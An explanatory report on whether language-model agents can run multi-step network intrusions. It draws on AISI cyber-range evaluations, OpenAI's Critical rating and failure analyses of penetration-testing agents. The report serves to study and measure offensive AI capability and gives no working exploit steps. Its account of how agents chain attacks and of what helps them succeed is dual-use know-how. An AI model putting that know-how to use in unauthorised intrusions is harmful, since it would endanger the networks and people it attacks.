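# Whether language models can carry out multi-step cyber operations when feedback is delayed

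## What a multi-step operation asks of a model

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more of it. Developers now connect these models to tools, so that a model can type a command into a computer, read the result and type the next command. Whether models can also carry out a cyber operation, an attempt to break into a network and achieve something inside it, matters to both defenders and criminals. Companies pay specialists to attack their networks with permission, which is called penetration testing, and these specialists are scarce. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimated worldwide shortfall of 4.7 million security workers. A model that can do penetration testing for a company could also attack networks for an intruder.

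An attack chain is a sequence of steps in which later steps need what earlier ones obtained. The defence company Lockheed Martin divided an intrusion into seven phases, and *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) drew on them to test one of Google's models. The intruder gathers information about the target, prepares a means of entry, delivers it, and uses it to gain a foothold, which is initial access to one machine inside the network. The intruder then makes that access last, sets up a channel for directing the machine from outside, and finally carries out the goal of the intrusion, such as copying files. Real intrusions repeat phases, because the intruder looks around again from each newly reached machine. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a much more detailed public catalogue of attacker behaviour called ATT&CK. Its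 October version lists 15 broad goals and 227 techniques for company systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

### Agents, test tasks and budgets

An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next action. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and limits. The model retains nothing between calls, so if the harness leaves a result out of the next prompt, the agent loses that result unless it can look it up again. Any test of an agent therefore tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out for agents in general.

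*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes three properties that are easily confused. The horizon is the number of steps the task requires. Context length is the amount of text the model can attend to at once. Memory is the whole system's ability to keep something learned at one step available many steps later. A model with a very long context window can still lose a password it found on Monday if the harness starts Tuesday's session with an empty context.

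Researchers mostly test these agents in two settings. One is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle solved by retrieving a hidden string. Deng and colleagues point out that designers normally build in one route to the string, whereas a real system may have no way in. A puzzle solver knows that the search is worth continuing and can tell at once from the string whether an attempt has worked.

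The other setting is the cyber range, a simulated network of many machines built for practising or testing attacks and defence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023, turned to ranges because even expert puzzles test particular skills in isolation, while real attacks link dozens of steps across many machines. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers a model from Anthropic, describes a 32-step range called "The Last Ones". AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours to complete.

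Small failure rates compound when each step depends on the one before. An agent that gets one try at each of 32 steps, and succeeds at each 95 per cent of the time, completes the chain about 19 per cent of the time. If it can retry each failed step once, the figure rises to about 92 per cent. Both figures assume that the chance of success at each step is unaffected by how earlier steps went, which is seldom true. The higher figure also assumes that the agent notices each failure in time to retry, which delayed feedback makes harder.

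A model's effort is also limited by its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt, measured in words or pieces of words called tokens. AISI caps the budget at 2.5 million tokens on its suite of narrow tasks so that it can compare models across years, and allows up to 100 million on its ranges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that the lower cap understates what current models can do. An agent that fails may have run out of tokens, and a failure rate alone doesn't show whether it did.

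### A decision problem with a hidden state

Suppose a technician arrives at an unfamiliar office where the third-floor staff cannot print. Nobody has a diagram of the network. The technician can look at cables, restart equipment, change settings and ask people questions, but cannot see the fault directly.

The standard mathematical model for such situations is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the classic account. The world is in some state $s$, which the agent cannot see. The agent takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the world got there. The agent then receives a reward and an observation $o$, which has probability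 $O(s',a,o)$. In an intrusion test, the reward may come only at the end, when the agent reaches the target or fails to.

Since the state is hidden, the agent works from a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After each action and observation it revises the belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum is the probability that the action led to $s'$. The factor in front measures how well $s'$ explains what the agent then saw, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a robot in a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal and the others look identical. A move goes in the intended direction nine times in ten and otherwise the opposite way, and a robot at a wall stays put. The robot is equally likely to start on any of the three ordinary squares.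 After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief is 10 per cent for the first square, 45 for the second and 45 for the fourth. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief for the fourth square rises to about 74 per cent. The robot has learned a good deal about where it is without seeing anything distinctive, because it knows how likely it was not to see the goal after moving from each square.

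The same model has no separate class of actions for gathering information. Restarting a switch may fix the problem the technician is working on, and it also shows which desks lose their connection. An agent has to weigh both effects of every action.

Simon, Libin and Mees (2025), in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, treat penetration testing this way. In their simulator, four facts about each machine can change: whether the agent has discovered it, can reach it, has compromised it, and what level of access it holds there. They trained small decision-making programs, not language models, and found that a record of past observations made learning up to four times faster. Adding this record to the program's input worked better than the more complex memory architectures they tried. An agent in a real operation would also need to track which credentials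 it holds and where they work, which attempts are still awaiting a response, which routes it has abandoned and why, and how much of its budget remains.

Nobody can solve the full model exactly for a realistic network. Three yes-or-no facts about each of eight machines allow up to $2^{24}$ combinations, nearly 17 million. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that earlier researchers coped by treating each machine as a separate problem, which discards much of what links the steps of an operation. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds that reliable values for the model's probabilities are hard to obtain outside a simulator. A language model skips the calculation and reasons about the situation in words, but nothing guarantees that its running account of the network is complete or consistent.

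### Three kinds of delayed feedback

The basic model also assumes that the agent acts, receives an observation, and then acts again. Feedback is delayed when evidence about whether an action worked comes much later, or after many other actions. Delayed feedback takes three forms, and each is worse in an ambiguous search, where many routes are possible and a failed attempt does not show which assumption was wrong.

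A technician changes a setting that the office computers will pick up only overnight. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes a delay in observing the state from a delay in carrying out the action. The technician sees no result in either case but should respond differently to each. If the change has already happened and only the report is late, repeating it is pointless or harmful, whereas a change still waiting in a queue can be withdrawn.

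*Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) explains that when observations arrive a fixed $\Delta$ steps late, an agent must remember the last state it saw and every action since. The number of situations it must tell apart therefore grows from $|S|$, the number of states, to $|S| \times |A|^{\Delta}$, where $|A|$ is the number of available actions. With ten actions and a delay of six steps, that is a millionfold increase. The paper also proves that this growth disappears when the effect of every action is certain, because the agent can then work out its current state. Delay is therefore a problem when combined with uncertainty, which is common in an ambiguous search. A technician with one possible cause of a printing fault to test can wait until morning for the result, but one with twenty possible causes and a four-hour wait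 for each must run several tests at once, remember which result belongs to which test, and accept that if printing resumes after two overlapping changes, it will be unclear which of them fixed it.

Real delays also vary in length. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) covers delays of any size. For a learner that repeats a task $K$ times, it gives methods whose total shortfall against the best fixed strategy grows roughly as $\sqrt{K+D}$ in the most favourable case, where $D$ is the sum of all the delays. Each unit of delay then adds about as much to the shortfall as one more run would. This is much less reassuring for an agent partway through its only run than for a system that gets thousands.

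A mistake may have no visible effect until many steps later. Suppose the technician writes the wrong socket number on a sketch of the floor at half past nine. Every command reports success until three in the afternoon, when a test that depends on the sketch gives a baffling result. A single pass or fail at the end helps little here, and Chen and colleagues, reviewing research on long tasks, observe that it becomes less informative as the number of steps grows. If the route is known, the technician can retrace it. In an ambiguous search, the bad result could come from a wrong route or from a slip on the right one, and an agent that mistakes a slip for a wrong route abandons a path it should have repaired.

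Real networks often return nothing after an intruder acts. The action may have failed, it may have worked but not yet had a visible effect, or a security system may have detected the intruder and cut off access. The simulator that Simon and colleagues used removes this ambiguity by immediately flagging every action as a success, a connection error, a permission error or an undefined error.

As the corridor robot shows, silence is still evidence, but it is weak when the search is ambiguous. If twenty causes look equally likely, and a correct fix goes unnoticed three times in ten because nobody prints that afternoon, one attempt followed by silence lowers the chance that its target was the cause from 5 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. It raises the chance for each of the others to only about 5.2 per cent. The technician has spent an afternoon and barely narrowed the search. An error message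 identifying the faulty assumption might have ruled out half the list.

Silence is even harder to interpret when an intruder may have been detected, because a defender may have changed the network in response. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026) uses a POMDP to model the defender's side of an attack on OT, the computers that run industrial equipment. The defender cannot see how far the attacker has got and has to infer it from network measurements, but both sides act at every time step. The network may therefore have changed by the time a late answer reaches the intruder. In AISI's spring 2026 tests, the ranges had no active defenders and imposed no penalty for setting off alerts, so silence could not mean that a defender had responded.

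### Knowledge, planning and coordination limits

Suppose a replacement switch, installed at the weekend, caused the printing fault because one of its ports has a wrong setting. At five o'clock the staff still cannot print, and the day could have gone in at least three different ways before that.

The technician may never have heard of the setting. This is a knowledge limit, where the person or model lacks a fact, technique or tool that the step needs. Or the technician may know the setting well but spend eight hours swapping cables without asking what changed at the weekend. This is a planning limit, a failure to choose well what to try, when to persist and when to stop. Or a colleague may find the bad port and note it as port 14, and the technician then corrects port 14 on the wrong switch. Both knew enough and chose sensible steps, but they failed at coordination, which means carrying results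 correctly across steps, machines or cooperating agents.

These cases can't be distinguished by the final outcome, and a record of the day helps only partly. Deng and colleagues used a workable rule to sort the records of failed agents. An agent that describes the right approach but gets the command wrong has a capability gap, which corresponds roughly to a knowledge limit. An agent that used its tools successfully earlier in the session but then loses its way falls into a different category, which covers both planning and coordination. The rule is hard to apply to an agent that never mentions the right approach. The technician who swaps cables all day may be stubborn, or may not know that there is anything else to check. Giving the technician the relevant page of the manual would show which, provided the page did not also reveal where to look.

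Researchers disagree about which of these limits, if any, holds back today's models. One view is that frontier models, the most capable of their time, can already run whole operations. The best evidence for this is that some have completed AISI's ranges from start to finish. Deng and colleagues argue that the main limit is planning and keeping track of the operation, and that more knowledge alone will not remove it. Wang and colleagues agree. A third view is that the limit is the harness, the software around the model, and that the same model would get further with a better one. Chen and colleagues report this for long tasks in general.

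## The view that frontier models can already run whole operations

An agent that completes an attack chain must have known enough, planned well enough and kept track of its results, at least on that network. The case for this view therefore rests on completed runs, and AISI has published the most important ones. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own models from different tests, mainly of how well they find and exploit unknown software flaws.

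### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

The network in "The Last Ones" has four sections and about 20 machines, according to AISI's July 2026 post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI's designers put a sequence of weaknesses into the network so that the agent has a route to find. The agent starts with access to the network, and its 32 steps run from exploring the network to taking full control of it.

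In April 2026 AISI reported ten attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, each with up to 100 million tokens. Three reached the end, which no model had done before, and the ten averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs must have averaged about 18, still more than Opus 4.6's average.

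The following month AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished 3 of 10. (AISI's first count for GPT-5.5 was 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.) AISI notes that capability can jump without the release of a new model, because a later version of the same model can be enough to change AISI's estimates.

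Ten attempts per model are too few to rank these models with any confidence. The scores are much better evidence that a model can finish the range than of how often it will. The two versions of Mythos Preview, for example, finished nine of 20 attempts between them, one with six and the other with three. If the versions were equally good, nine successes would split at least that unevenly about 37 per cent of the time.

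Compounding also makes a small improvement at each step look like a large one overall. An agent that gets one try at each of 32 equally hard steps must succeed at each step about 96.3 per cent of the time to finish 3 runs in 10, and about 98.4 per cent of the time to finish 6 in 10. Completed runs could therefore double because the agent became more reliable at each step, with its failure rate falling from 3.7 to 1.6 per cent, rather than because it gained a new kind of ability.

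AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, according to the technology news site The Decoder, but it went unsolved for longer. The first version of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both failed to complete it. Both got stuck on the ordinary office computers between the intruder and the industrial equipment, so their failures showed little about their skill with industrial systems. The newer version of Mythos Preview then completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. The number of steps is evidently a poor guide to a range's difficulty, since a single step can require any amount of searching.

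A failed run is also hard to interpret. AISI's July post reports tests of publicly downloadable models, including GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that matched Opus 4.6 on "The Last Ones" up to step 11 and then stopped making progress. AISI concedes that it cannot tell from how far an agent got whether the agent lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Neither limit stopped the agent in a completed run, so the argument relies more on the few complete runs than on the average number of steps.

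### Success grows with the token budget

In AISI's April results on "The Last Ones", every model completed more steps on average as it used more tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI expects that it would have gone further with more, and finds that recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do.

Extra tokens help partly by giving the agent second chances. If an agent has probability $p$ of getting through a step on one try, and its tries are independent, then its chance of getting through within $k$ tries is

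$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 30 per cent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is about 97 per cent. But the agent must notice each failure and do something different next time, because repeating the same mistake gains nothing. Older models may benefit less from extra tries because they fail to do this, although AISI's curves alone cannot confirm it.

If the agent lacks a fact that a step requires and has no way to find it, $p$ is zero and no budget will help. A curve that is still rising at 100 million tokens is therefore some evidence that not all the agents were stuck for lack of knowledge. This evidence is limited because the curve is an average, and a few runs may be progressing while others are permanently stuck at a step.

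The token budgets in these tests cost little. AISI put the price of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model whose weights are public. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of these models and performed worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older. But a model need not be reliable if its user can afford repeated attempts. At 3 successes in 10, ten independent attempts give a 97 per cent chance of at least one complete run. Nobody was there to notice the failed attempts in "The Last Ones", and the calculation carries over to a real intrusion only if failures go unnoticed there too.

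### Longer tasks, measured in human hours

AISI also measures progress in a way that does not depend on any one range. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a suite of narrow, self-contained problems. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's successes and failures to calculate the model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task.

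To describe the trend, AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models of each period:

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

Here $h_0$ is the horizon at the start, $t$ is the time since then and $d$ is the time the horizon takes to double. In November 2025 AISI estimated $d$ at eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Horizons would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second.

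Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The suite has six tasks that AISI expects to take an expert at least eight hours, the longest of them 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time within the cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted the cap. At the February rate, the horizon would take about 26 months, or five and a half doublings, to grow from 16 minutes to 12 hours, but Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview appeared a little over six months apart. This comparison somewhat overstates the progress, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest model of its time at cyber tasks. AISI cannot say where Mythos Preview's horizon lies, because the suite's tasks are too short to show where such models begin to fail.

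AISI has only a few human timings for the six tasks at the top of this scale. The overall trend is more robust, since leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate of the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. Because two suites of tasks in related fields show nearly the same growth rate, the growth is unlikely to be an accident of AISI's choice of tasks.

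It is less clear how much the 12-hour horizon implies about whole operations. AISI left its ranges out of the calculation because it had only two. A 12-hour puzzle requires persistence, but it is one self-contained problem, and the solver never has to remember which of 20 machines a password worked on. A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do whatever an expert does in 12 hours. AISI warns that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

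By May 2026 the suite was nearly too easy to be a useful measure. Without the token cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. No model had completed an expert-level task before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of them with a budget of 50 million tokens. AISI said it would build harder ranges.

### Zero Energy

The hardest of the new ranges, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped build the range and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, helped review its security design. The network has separate domains for corporate systems, management and research.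 Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators' work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors individual machines for signs of attack.

AISI planted no route through the Zero Energy network. According to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose was to find out whether a model could discover one unaided. The designers did not know of a way in, and most of what an agent tried could have been a dead end. In "The Last Ones", by contrast, an agent that keeps looking will eventually find the next link in a chain of prepared weaknesses. Of AISI's published ranges, Zero Energy comes closest to an ambiguous search. The agents were told to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and received no further guidance.

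AISI ran three OpenAI models on the range and published the results on 1 December 2026. The table gives each model's outcomes and medians from Zorz and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

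An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Headlines reported GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. That model's typical run took nearly three times as long. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months that people had spent on the range. Thesis9 objects that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it. AISI hasn't published an estimate of how long a human team would need, and it can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than "The Last Ones".

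Twelve successes in a row are stronger evidence of reliability than any result from the spring, but they do not establish that the model never fails. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would still succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20. Even that rate is high for a long chain of steps. If the route through Zero Energy had 32 equally hard steps and the agent had one try at each, it would need a success rate above 99 per cent per step to finish 78 per cent of the time. The agents more likely made many mistakes and recovered from them.

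The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. A total like this normally counts the same text many times, because the harness resends the history with each call. Even so, the agent had to keep track of what it had learned through more than 15 hours of work, and in all 12 runs it did so well enough to finish. This result counts against the view that agents generally lose track of what they have learned in long operations.

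AISI found the models' methods as striking as their scores. It describes their work as "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen in its ranges before. The models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different parts of the network, and built or repaired tools when they had none that worked. This behaviour is relevant to all three suspected limits. Designing an experiment to decide between two explanations is planning, and combining findings from separate systems is coordination. The agents also had no internet access, so their knowledge came from training, the machines in the range or their own experiments.

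This is still AISI's interpretation of the agents' records. The published accounts give no figures for how many hypotheses the agents tried, how long they held on to wrong ones, or how often they had to rediscover something they had forgotten. An agent with 15 hours and no penalty for errors can waste a lot of effort and still succeed. The two Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so their results on this range can't show which limit would stop them on a harder task.

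GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every attempt on the same range where GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time. Thesis9 notes AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A better harness might also have narrowed the gap, but the results leave little doubt that the model matters a great deal.

### What the set-up made easier

A misconfigured router in the range gave all the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. They could reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines that face the outside world, though they still had no login credentials. AISI describes this as a position of assumed compromise, roughly that of an intruder who already has a foothold. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test starting outside the network and starting with a foothold separately.

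The error does not explain why the Astra models succeeded where Sol failed, since all three had the same advantage, but it does limit what their success covers. "The Last Ones" also begins after the intruder has gained access to the network. The ranges on which this view mainly relies therefore leave out much of the first half of an intrusion, up to the point where the attacker gains a foothold from outside. AISI has shown models completing the part after that point, which is less than a whole operation. That part contains most of the long-range planning, so the result still bears directly on whether models can sustain a chain of dependent steps.

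Other conditions favoured the agents. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system was monitoring or responding to alarms. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The objective was also narrow, so an agent could reach it without showing that it could stay hidden, keep its access or do damage on a live network.

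The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. Thesis9 points out that a small network has fewer ways in but also less to search. Having less to search could matter a great deal when the search is ambiguous. Even with no planted route, Zero Energy may have had fewer possibilities to check than an ordinary company's network.

AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which include training to refuse harmful requests and filters that detect misuse. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use. Disabling the safeguards was the right choice for testing what the models can do, because a refusal would have looked like a failure and taught AISI nothing about planning or skill. The warning concerns the separate question of who can get a model to carry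 out such an operation.

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". According to Zorz, it thinks a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve on them. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a post by AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026 and sees no sign that progress is slowing. It has tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so nobody knows how Anthropic's or Google's would compare.

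### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards they require. Its highest rating is Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for a Critical rating in cyber capability, and a model needs to meet only one.

One condition is that the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The other is that the model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new strategy for a complete attack on a hardened target, meaning one with strengthened defences.

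OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, one level below Critical. In August 2026 it wrote that it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, making Astra the first model it had rated Critical.

The evidence in that announcement is mostly about finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known weaknesses into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it also tested the model on 20 serious flaws made public more recently. GPT-6 Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol with much less output, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Human experts then set it to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In each, it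 found new weaknesses and combined them into working attacks.

These results are strong evidence that lack of knowledge isn't what limits models, at least on this sort of task. They are weaker evidence about long operations. Finding a flaw in a browser can take a lot of ingenuity, but the researcher works on one program, can rerun it at will and usually learns quickly whether an idea has worked. An intruder moving through a company's network often has none of these advantages.

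Zero Energy added evidence that OpenAI lacked, because its agents had a goal but no planted route and still worked out an attack on a network that AISI had made an effort to secure. AISI therefore regards its results as support for the Critical rating, particularly the condition about complete attacks. OpenAI has since also given that rating to both GPT-6.2 models. The two organisations reached their conclusions from largely different tests, which makes the case stronger than either set of results alone.

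OpenAI also had reasons not to give the rating lightly. It delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and it restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. AISI has no commercial motive to exaggerate those abilities, though OpenAI may, since a reputation for dangerous power can be good advertising.

The remaining disagreement is largely over the word "hardened". *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber skills, found a sharp rise in ability but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's two conditions don't specify how much protection a target must have. Zero Energy was well designed by the standards of ordinary companies, but it had no defenders on duty and one of its standard protections was switched off. Whether the Astra models have beaten a hardened target depends on whether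 one gives more weight to Zero Energy's design or to its missing defenses.

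## The view that planning and keeping track are the main limit

The argument that agents choose and remember badly rests mostly on failed runs. Deng and colleagues made it most fully in February 2026. They tested five published penetration-testing systems on three sets of targets, then read the records to find out what had gone wrong.

### Two hundred failed runs

The easiest targets were in XBOW, a set of 104 web puzzles that usually take one to three steps. The middle group was 13 single machines, each of which the agent had to take over from start to finish. The hardest was GOAD, a simulated company network of five Windows machines, where a successful attack links five to ten steps across several machines. Each system ran with four models, including GPT-4o, the oldest, and GPT-5, the most successful.

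Two of the researchers sorted 200 failed runs, 40 from each system, by cause. They attributed 42 per cent to capability gaps. In 26 per cent the agent lacked a tool or got a command's syntax wrong, and in 16 per cent it misread a tool's output or lacked a fact. They attributed the other 58 per cent to "complexity barriers", meaning that the agent had the means to continue but planned badly or lost track of its work. It forgot something it had found earlier (18 per cent), committed too soon to one approach (16 per cent), kept gathering information without acting on it (12 per cent), or completed separate stages but failed to connect them (12 per cent).

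Deng and colleagues' figure of 58 per cent combines two kinds of failure. Coordination failures (forgetting a result or failing to join stages) make up 30 per cent of all failures, and planning failures (committing too soon or never acting) make up 28 per cent. The combined figure therefore doesn't show that poor planning matters more than poor coordination.

The main type of failure changed with the length of the task. Capability gaps made up 68 per cent of failures on XBOW, while planning and state failures made up 79 per cent on GOAD, where tasks are longer. This is what one would expect if each extra step adds results to keep track of and routes to choose between.

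A separate experiment suggests why agents forget. The researchers gave three older models 50 short instructions from a penetration test, each with one correct response, and added growing amounts of realistic but irrelevant output. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent until the text filled about 40 per cent of the context window, which is the most text a model can attend to at once. It fell to 78 per cent when the window was 60 per cent full, and to 61 per cent when it was 80 per cent full. The most common error was ignoring relevant information that was still in the window, so a long context window does not guarantee that an agent will use what is in it.

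Deng and colleagues argue that all the planning and state failures happen because agents cannot judge how hard a task is while working on it. An agent that can't tell whether a route needs three more steps or thirty has no good reason to leave it. PentestGPT, an older system from some of the same researchers, tried an average of 3.2 routes per machine and went 12.4 steps down a route before switching. Their new system, PentestGPT v2, estimates the difficulty of each route as it goes. It tried 7.8 routes and switched after 5.1 steps.

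Other researchers have seen similar behaviour. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) found that agents on capture-the-flag tasks could generally use the tools they had, but made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost. They rarely saved intermediate results and often redid work. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tested agents on non-security tasks that required choosing from a very large collection of software tools. The agents often left a workable path and failed to return to it, even when they had already retrieved the tools they needed.

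### What happened when the agents got help

If planning and memory are the limit, helping an agent with them should prevent failures that better tools do not. Deng and colleagues report that adding difficulty estimates did this, cutting the rate of planning and state failures from 58 to 27 per cent while leaving the rate of capability gaps unchanged.

This is the most direct evidence for the paper's diagnosis, but the paper mentions it only in passing, without a table or an explanation of what the percentages are shares of. They cannot be shares of the remaining failures, because 27 and 42 add up to only 69. They make sense as shares of all the attempts that would have failed without the help. In that case, about 31 per cent of those attempts now succeeded, and planning and state failures still made up 39 per cent of the remaining failures. The unchanged rate of capability gaps is also a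 little surprising, because an agent that stops wandering should reach new steps, and some of those should be beyond its technical skill.

The paper gives fuller results for another test, in which the researchers started with a basic agent running GPT-5.2 and added one kind of help at a time.

| Version of the agent | XBOW puzzles solved | Single machines taken over (of 13) | GOAD machines taken over (of 5) |
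|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools and reference material | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty estimates as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With a separate memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

On GOAD, adding better tools did not increase the number of machines taken over, while adding difficulty estimates and adding memory each increased it by one. This fits the view that long chains of steps fail for lack of planning and record-keeping. One machine out of five is a small difference, though the full system took over the same four machines in all three trials. The later gains may also have depended on the tools, since those were always added first. Testing this would require a version with the planning help but without the tools.

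The XBOW results fit the diagnosis less well. The researchers had classed 68 per cent of failures there as capability gaps, yet better tools raised the score by 14 points, while the planning and memory help raised it by 17. In an earlier check, giving PentestGPT the tool documentation it lacked raised its XBOW score from 27 to 38 per cent. The researchers take this as confirmation that engineering can reduce capability gaps, but the documentation fixed only about 15 per cent of that system's failures. Other kinds of technical help might have fixed more, and GPT-5.2 probably had fewer gaps than the models in the 200 runs. Even so, how a failure is classed seems to be a weak guide to what would have prevented it.

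### Can anyone sort failures this cleanly?

Deng and colleagues' rule for sorting the records treats an agent's successful use of tools earlier in a session as a sign that it knew enough to continue, but this is weak evidence. An agent may scan a network well at step two and know nothing about the technique it needs at step nine. It will then never describe the right approach, and it will probably wander, so the rule will tend to class its ignorance as bad planning. The problem grows with the length of the run, because an agent facing a two-step puzzle may fail before any tool has worked, whereas almost every failed run on a ten-step chain contains some earlier success. Part of the shift from 68 per cent capability gaps to 79 per cent planning and state failures could therefore come from the rule itself. The GOAD column in the table is the best reason to think that the rule does not explain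 the whole shift.

Deng and colleagues' own examples are hard to classify as failures of planning or of knowledge. On one difficult machine, PentestGPT made 47 failed attempts to crack a password and never considered another way in. PentestGPT v2 gave up on the password sooner and found the other way in. Its reference library had also supplied a document describing the technique it needed, so the improvement may not be due to planning alone. On another machine, PentestGPT v2 encountered a communication protocol with no public documentation, tried three times and abandoned the route. The researchers count this among the planning failures that better tools cannot fix. By the definitions used in this report, it looks at least as much like a knowledge limit, since neither the model nor its library contained anything about the protocol.

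The two researchers sorted the runs independently and settled their differences by discussion, but they do not report how often they agreed before discussion. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Agent*, report agreement and allow a run to have several causes. They ran three systems on 20 tasks, each with a single target and a publicly known flaw that the agent was told to exploit. Of 360 runs, 291 failed. Two researchers' labels had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.71 on a sample of 60 failures and 0.65 on the full set, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These scores are respectable, but they suggest that the labels still depended a good deal on judgement.

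The average failed run had more than four of the nine listed causes. In 80.8 per cent of failures the agent could not turn a known flaw into a working procedure. In 66.7 per cent it repeated something that had already failed, and in 56 per cent it drifted from the right path. Since the first two figures add to 147.5 per cent, at least 47.5 per cent of the failed runs must have had both a technical problem and a planning or memory problem. Assigning a single cause to those runs would leave out at least one of these problems.

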